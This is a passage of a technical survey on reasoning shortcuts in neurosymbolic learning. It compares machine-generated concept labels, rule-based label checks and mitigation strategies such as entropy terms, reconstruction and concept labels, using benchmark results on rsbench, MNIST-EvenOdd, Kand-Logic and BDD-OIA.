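| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

A learned layer can compensate for wrong concepts, so it can be accurate even when the concepts are wrong. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, and its concept accuracy is probably high only because most concepts are absent from any one image. The experiment doesn't compare random and consistent errors at equal error rates, so some of the gap may come from machine labels with error rates above 25%.

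They also propose ranking labelling models by the correlation between label errors and features. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP), yet it did worst under the fixed rule. An engineer who plans to use fixed rules should therefore test the labels with those rules. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) reports a similar problem in statistics, where the most accurate labelling method on one dataset gave an estimated effect the wrong sign.

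### Checking labels against the rules

A program can apply the rules to the vision-language model's concept labels and compare the result with the known final label. If the two differ, and the rules and final label are correct, at least one concept label is wrong.

For digit sums, this check is very effective against random errors. Suppose a model mislabels each digit of the pair (4,5) independently 10% of the time and is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong digits. About 19% of the labelled pairs then contain an error. After the engineer discards every pair that doesn't add up to 9, only 0.14% of the remaining pairs contain one. But if the model consistently labels 4s as 5 and 5s as 4, every such pair still adds up to 9, so the check catches none of these errors.

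The driving rule is less strict. The next table shows frames with a pedestrian and no red light, labelled by a model that gets each of the two concepts wrong 10% of the time:

| Machine label | Share before the check | Implied action | Share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only (correct) | 81% | Stop | 89.0% |
| Pedestrian and red light | 9% | Stop | 9.9% |
| Neither | 9% | Go | Removed |
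| Red light only | 1% | Stop | 1.1% |

The check removes most of the missed pedestrians but none of the false red lights, whose share rises from 10% to 11%. The remaining errors are the ones that can teach the network a shortcut, because they all imply the correct action. Model B's red-coat errors would all pass the check.

Discarding a frame also wastes information if the labelling model provides probabilities. Suppose it gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.45 and a red light 0.10 in a frame labelled "stop". Rounding both down gives "neither", which contradicts the label. If the program keeps only the combinations that imply "stop" and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, the probability of a pedestrian rises to 0.89. The fixed pretrained network in the abductive learning experiments chose among explanations in a similar way. The method relies on the model's probabilities being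 reasonable, and it can't correct the error when the model confidently mistakes one concept for another that implies the same action.

A contradiction doesn't always mean the machine label is wrong, since even the human labels for left turns in BDD-OIA often contradict the action. The question also has to include the definition that the rules use. If a model is asked only "is there a pedestrian?", it will report people whom BDD-OIA leaves out because the car isn't stopping for them.

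### Where human labels are still needed

Direct evidence on reasoning shortcuts is scarce. In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model scores how strongly each symbol in the rules is present in an image. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) combines such models with generated programs and reduces shortcut learning by editing the language in which the programs are written. But most measurements of concept quality come from concept bottleneck models, which usually learn the final layer instead of using given rules.

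In that setting, a few human labels can help a great deal. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, used human labels for 340 images and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a concept from labelled images with similar features. Its uncertainty grows for images unlike any labelled one, and they used this to choose which concepts to label next. The table shows concept F1, with CLIP's image features for the Gaussian process:

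| Dataset | Best model with machine labels only | Ordinary network, 340 labelled images | Gaussian process, 340 labelled images | Ordinary network, all images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The Gaussian process uses the pretrained features but not CLIP's text descriptions. Features from DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, gave similar scores on three datasets and a better score on CUB (0.89). The benefit therefore comes from spreading human labels to similar images, not from machine labels. Machine labels alone beat 340 human labels in an ordinary network only on CUB, where Grounding DINO's labels were already accurate.

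Machine labels are most likely to be enough for everyday objects in ordinary photographs, especially if mistakes in the concepts usually change the final label. People are still needed to label specialised images such as skin lesions, spatial concepts such as which lane is free, and concepts defined by the dataset's own conventions. People are also needed to label pairs of concepts that the rules treat alike, such as pedestrians and red lights, because the rules can't reveal when a model confuses them. A solver can identify these pairs by listing the task's shortcuts.

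Spot checks should sample "present" and "absent" labels separately, because 100 random frames would contain only about 12 examples of the average BDD-OIA concept. If a person checks 50 random "present" labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate among such labels is below about 6% with 95% confidence. The labels could still be consistently wrong for a small group, so the engineer should also check night scenes, rain and unusual clothing separately. Blank labels should be checked by group too. If the vision-language model gives no answer for any pedestrian in a red coat, the network gets no concept labels for that group, and a shortcut there remains possible.

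Human checkers also make mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a second review of nearly 3,000 difficult photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. For about half of them, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's label, either alone or alongside the earlier human one. A second person should therefore review disagreements without knowing which label came from the machine. The engineer should also keep some of the checked images out of training to test the finished model's concepts.

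## How the strategies compare and combine on benchmarks

Researchers can use held-out concept labels to compare strategies, but only if all the strategies train on the same data. The benchmark suite rsbench provides that data and includes the counting program countrss. F1 scores in this section are on a scale from 0 to 100.

### What rsbench controls

Bortolotti and colleagues collected eight tasks, each with its rules in a standard file format and concept labels for testing:

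| Task | Input | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, MNIST-EvenOdd | Two digits, in selected pairs | Their sum |
| MNIST-Math | Several digits | The results of a system of equations |
| MNLogic | Images of 0s and 1s | Whether they satisfy a logical formula |
| Kand-Logic | Pictures of simple figures | Whether the pictures fit a pattern |
| CLE4EVR | A computer-generated 3D scene | Whether two objects share both colour and shape |
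| BDD-OIA | A dashcam frame | Which driving actions are safe |
| SDD-OIA | A computer-generated traffic scene | Which driving actions are safe |

Most tasks have a generator that lets an engineer choose which combinations of concepts appear in the training data and reserve others for testing. For SDD-OIA, the generator picks an action, then concepts that imply it, and renders a scene showing them. The engineer therefore knows the support exactly, which is impossible with real dashcam frames.

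SDD-OIA also makes the ambulance example testable. The model learns the ordinary traffic rules, and the test then applies emergency rules to the same concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model without any mitigation beyond a few concept labels for one of them:

| Label F1 / concept F1 | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | SDD-OIA, emergency rules (label F1 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
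| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model, some concept labels | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| Network on CLIP features | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

No model has a concept F1 above 61 on any of the three tasks. The concept bottleneck model does best on this measure, using concept labels for 100 examples of MNIST-EvenOdd, 20 of Kand-Logic and about 700 of SDD-OIA. Scores for the last two models are less reliable because these models have no explicit concepts, and estimating concepts from their internal activations adds noise.

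Under the emergency rules, DeepProbLog loses 18 points of label F1 and Logic Tensor Networks lose 10, although their concept F1 scores are almost equal. Concept F1 gives every concept the same weight, but the loss in label F1 depends on the concepts that the new rules treat differently. When a possible rule change is known, it is better to test the models under it directly.

### MNIST-EvenOdd in full

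The most complete comparison of mitigation strategies is on MNIST-EvenOdd, where training covers 16 of the 100 digit pairs. In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction, the entropy term and concept labels for the digits 4 and 9, alone and in every combination. All the networks process each digit separately. The table gives label F1 / concept F1, averaged over ten runs:

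| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction, entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction, concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
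| Entropy, concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No single strategy is sufficient for any method. Entropy and concept labels together work well for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Adding reconstruction to these two improves DeepProbLog by another eight points. With the Semantic Loss, no combination gets above 61.5.

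The pairing works because the two strategies address different shortcuts. If all 16 pairs are equally common, the entropy term is 0.53 or 0.58 for the two shortcuts that use only three digit values, but 0.02 for both the intended map and the one-to-one shortcut that shifts every digit by five. The labels for 4 and 9 rule out that shift. With the labels alone, the network still ends up in collapsed solutions, and the entropy term pushes it away from them.

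Logic Tensor Networks with the entropy term score 53.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 between runs, so each run must have ended with roughly half the concepts right. If about half the runs had found the right names and the rest had found the shift, the scores would have varied far more.

Some strategies reduce label F1. Reconstruction lowers it from 98.1 to 76.3 for Logic Tensor Networks and from 85.1 to 79.8 for DeepProbLog, without improving the concepts. The entropy term lowers it by 16 points for Logic Tensor Networks. The combinations that fix the concepts do not reduce label F1, and DeepProbLog predicts labels better with all three strategies than with none.

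Label F1 alone is a poor measure of whether a strategy prevents shortcuts. Adding only the entropy term to DeepProbLog raises its label F1 by 13 points to 98.1, but its concept F1 stays at 0.1, so the term helped the network fit a shortcut.

### The 2025 rerun

Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the comparison with the code from the 2023 study. These are their label F1 and concept F1 scores:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
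|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 / 4 | 99 / 4 | 66 / 5 |
| Reconstruction | 74 / 7 | 99 / 1 | 71 / 5 |
| Entropy | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 | 85 / 55 |
| Concept labels | 84 / 1 | 99 / 22 | 78 / 12 |
| Reconstruction, entropy | 85 / 9 | 99 / 1 | 81 / 61 |
| Reconstruction, concept labels | 84 / 1 | 99 / 46 | 75 / 10 |
| Entropy, concept labels | 97 / 96 | 99 / 31 | 98 / 98 |
| All three | 97 / 98 | 99 / 35 | 94 / 95 |

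Both studies find that every strategy fails when used alone, that entropy with concept labels is enough for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and that the Semantic Loss does best with reconstruction and concept labels. Adding the entropy term to reconstruction and concept labels lowers the Semantic Loss's concept F1 by 14 points in the first study and 11 in the second. The standard deviations are 7 to 10 points, so these drops could be due to chance.

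The two sets of results differ on the labels. In the rerun, Logic Tensor Networks have a label F1 of 85 or less in every row that does not combine entropy with concept labels, so the large loss from reconstruction in 2023 is not visible as a separate effect. The first row is also a poor baseline for measuring losses, because Andolfi and Giunchiglia took its scores from rsbench instead of running the 2023 code.

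Concept labels for just two digits require many labelled images in these experiments, because they cover every 4 and every 9 in the training set. Half the digit pairs contain one of the two, so if all pairs are equally common, about 3,360 images need labels for 6,720 training examples. Prototypes used only one labelled image per digit and reached a concept F1 of at least 95 with all three methods.

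### Why a strategy works for one method and not another

Because the three methods have the same deterministic shortcuts, the differences must come from how training proceeds before the network is certain.

The Semantic Loss uses a separate label layer, which can learn the right sums from features that don't match the predicted concepts, so label F1 stays at about 99 in every row. Marconato and colleagues think this flexibility probably explains why most strategies barely improve the concepts learned with the Semantic Loss. In DeepProbLog, the label has to come from the concepts, so changing the concepts directly affects the label loss.

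In the rerun, Logic Tensor Networks set the truth of "the first digit is 4 and the second is 6" to the smaller of the two probabilities, whereas DeepProbLog multiplies them. If both probabilities are 0.5, the statement has the value 0.5 in Logic Tensor Networks and 0.25 in DeepProbLog. Logic Tensor Networks may therefore be penalized less for spreading probability over several digits, which the entropy term permits.

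Andolfi and Giunchiglia also weighted the entropy term differently, at 10 for Logic Tensor Networks and 1 for DeepProbLog. This may explain part of the apparent difference between the methods, although the same weight has different effects on different losses.

They also tried two further methods with one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies. One is abductive learning. The other is CCN+, which builds the constraints into the network's output. The scores are concept F1:

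| Use of the labelled digits | Abductive learning | CCN+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| During the main training only | 64 | 24 |
| Pretraining only | 89 | 22 |

Pretraining alone gave DeepProbLog only 55, so abductive learning makes better use of the same images. This is probably because abductive learning chooses pseudo-labels close to the network's current predictions, which are often right after pretraining.

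Yet with both pretraining and continued labels, abductive learning had a label accuracy of 90% and a label F1 of only 17. Andolfi and Giunchiglia conclude that its concepts do not serve the final task well. A simpler explanation may be that label F1 is averaged over all 17 possible sums. The 16 training pairs have only three different sums (6, 10 and 12). If the test pairs have the same sums, a model could have an F1 of 95 on each of them but output each of the other 14 sums at least once by mistake. Those 14 sums would each have an F1 of 0, so the average would be (3 × 95) / 17 ≈ 17. Label accuracy and label F1 should therefore be reported together.

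### Kand-Logic

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's comparison on Kand-Logic leaves out reconstruction and the entropy term, so it only compares ways of using labelled figures. In the table, a detector locates each figure and separate networks predict its shape and colour. The scores are label F1 / concept F1:

| Use of the labelled figures | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
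| None | 33 / 25 | 33 / 20 | 34 / 22 |
| During the main training only | 62 / 68 | 33 / 60 | 36 / 52 |
| Pretraining only | 80 / 91 | 76 / 90 | 74 / 90 |
| Pretraining and main training | 50 / 76 | 33 / 87 | 39 / 87 |
| Prototypes | 99 / 94 | 88 / 92 | 78 / 90 |

With the same method, keeping the concept labels during the main training improved pretrained models on MNIST-EvenOdd but makes them worse here, especially at predicting the final label.

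A model that gives the same answer to every yes-or-no question gets a label F1 of 33 when both answers are equally common. The Semantic Loss model in the fourth row does this even though its concept F1 is 87. It doesn't use its rules at test time, so good concepts cannot produce correct labels if the label layer has learned nothing.

The rsbench results are better evidence of shortcuts because the unmitigated models in the first row had not learned the task. On rsbench, DeepProbLog had a label F1 of 87 but a concept F1 of 25.

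### Combinations that conflict

Smoothing conflicts with both concept labels and reconstruction, as Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview. If smoothing allows the most probable of ten digits to be at most nine times as probable as the least probable, no digit can have a probability above 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. Labelling an image as a 4 sets a target probability of 1, so the loss on that label cannot fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69. A decoder given a digit sampled from the same distribution gets the wrong digit at least half the time. Raising the weight of one loss shifts the trade-off but does not remove the conflict.

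The entropy term can conflict with concept labels when some concepts are rare, because it rewards predicting every value equally often. In digit tasks the values are almost equally common, which may be why combining the two works so well there.

Other combinations are compatible but redundant. In the running example, the sum and the product leave four one-to-one maps, so adding a shared decoder removes none of them. Reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning overlap even more, because all three mainly discourage merging.

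Each added loss also needs a weight. Trying five values for each of three weights gives 125 settings, and an engineer has to train several models for each setting to see how much the results vary between runs. The overview warns that objectives that combine several losses can be hard to optimise.

### When the model also learns its rules

The strategies are less effective when the model also learns the final layer. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call it a joint reasoning shortcut when the learned concepts, rules or both are wrong in a way that no renaming can fix. For MNIST-SumParity with only the digits 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts with fixed rules and about 100,000 joint ones.

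For example, a model can reduce each digit to its parity and subtract the second parity from the first. This gives the right answer on training data that contains only pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and odd digits followed by even ones. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on such data and tested it on the missing pairs. They supplied concept labels, examples that show the final layer the right label for true concepts, or both:

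| Supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels only | 99 | 1 |
| Examples for the rules | 99 | 1 |
| Concept labels | 97 | 40 |
| Both, for all the training data | 97 | 97 |

Even with both, the learned rules scored only 69 (standard deviation 27) on the new pairs when given the true concepts.

On ordinary digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts, all five models that learned their rules also learned good concepts, with F1 between 80 and 99. On 3D scenes with two to four objects, two such models had a label F1 of 99, but their concept scores were 19 and 22 and their rule scores were 1. The label-free losses, which did not improve the concepts on digit parity, did not improve the learned rules either, no matter how many concept labels the researchers supplied.

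### The strategies by type of shortcut

In the next table, "Removed" means no shortcut of that type minimises the combined loss if the assumption holds. "Some removed" means only shortcuts that meet the new condition remain. "Discouraged" means training may avoid shortcuts of that type but is not guaranteed to. Every removal also depends on the idealisations behind the count.

| Strategy | Collapsing | One-to-one | Entangled | Mixture | Main assumption | Cost |
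|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processing | Some removed | Some removed | Removed across objects | Some removed | Objects recur in different combinations | A detector, if objects must be found |
| Extra task | Some removed | Some removed | Some removed | Some removed | The task breaks the remaining symmetries | Labels for the task |
| Hard rule | Some removed | Some removed | Some removed | Some removed | The rule is always true | Expert time |
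| Soft rule | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | The rule is usually true | Expert time |
| Reconstruction | Removed | Untouched | Removed if they merge | Removed with full data | The decoder redraws single objects, and the style code contains no concepts | Training a decoder |
| Entropy term | Discouraged | Untouched | Untouched or favoured | Untouched or favoured | Concept values are equally common | One weight |
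| Smoothing | Replaced by mixtures | Replaced by mixtures | Replaced by mixtures | Favoured | A firm limit on confidence | Less certain concepts |
| Random abduction | Discouraged | Untouched | Replaced by mixtures | Favoured if objects are read together | Objects recur widely | An abduction program, unstable runs |
| Contrastive learning | Discouraged | Untouched | Untouched or favoured | Discouraged | Alterations preserve the concepts | Choosing alterations |
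| Pretraining | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | The starting point is near the intended map | Other data or a few concept labels |
| Concept labels | Removed where labelled | Removed where labelled | Removed where labelled | Removed where labelled | The annotations are correct | Human annotation |
| Prototypes | Removed | Removed for values with an example | Removed for values with an example | Discouraged | Each concept forms its own cluster | At least one labelled image per value |
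| Labels from a vision-language model | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged | Errors are random | Queries and human checks |

Experiments cover only part of this table. The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten strategies against four groups of benchmarks and marks 26 of the 40 combinations as not evaluated, although the 2023 study reports results for a few of these, such as the entropy term on digit tasks. The overview also lists reconstruction as preventing every shortcut on the MNIST-Addition family, which the MNIST-EvenOdd scores contradict.

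The running example allows an exact comparison of the strategies. Each row below starts from the pairs (4,5) and (3,2), their sums and a shared reader, and gives the number of maps that minimise every loss. The four digits are equally common.

| Added to the two sums | Surviving maps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A soft rule | 60 |
| The pair (5,5) or the pair (5,3) | 6 |
| Both pairs | 1 |
| "Is the first digit larger?" | 15 |
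| The product | 4 |
| The comparison and the product | 1 |
| A decoder for the whole pair | 60 |
| Separate decoders for left and right | 48 |
| The same decoder for each image | 36 |
| The entropy term or a contrastive loss | 36 |
| Known digit frequencies | 4 |
| A label for the 4 | 6 |
| Labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |
| The same decoder and a label for the 4 | 2 |
| The same decoder and the comparison | 9 |
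| The same decoder, the comparison and a label for the 4 | 1 |
| A prototype for each of the four digits | 1 |

In the second-to-last row, three incomplete strategies complement each other. The label fixes the 4, and the sum then fixes the 5. The comparison leaves (3,2), (4,1) and (5,0) as possible readings of the 3 and the 2. The decoder rules out the last two because they reuse the values 4 and 5.

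### An order of decisions

1. List the later uses of the concepts and the mistakes that would do damage there. If nobody will reuse, explain or verify the concepts, label accuracy may be enough.
2. Write down which combinations of concepts the training data contains, and search for shortcuts with a solver. Include maps that merge concepts.
3. Process objects separately where possible, then search again.
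4. Look for existing labels or reliable rules that would exclude the remaining harmful shortcuts. Check each candidate with the solver before collecting anything.
5. Buy concept labels for the shortcuts that are left, with at least one example of every value. Prototypes are a good first choice if the concepts look alike from image to image.
6. If trained models still use only a few concept values, add the entropy term, or reconstruct single objects if some values are rare.
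7. Test on concept labels that played no part in training, and on new combinations or changed rules. If harmful shortcuts remain, use an ensemble such as bears to flag the uncertain concepts.

To judge a result, other researchers need the shortcut count, along with the support and network structure it assumes. They also need label accuracy, label F1, concept F1 and collapse, measured with the same code for the model with and without the strategy. An average can hide one dangerous confusion, so a table of true against predicted values is useful for each important concept. A report should also give the spread over random seeds and describe any matching of predicted to true concepts before scoring. It should state the number of labelled images, how the researchers chose them, and whether concept labels influenced the choice of weights or the final model.
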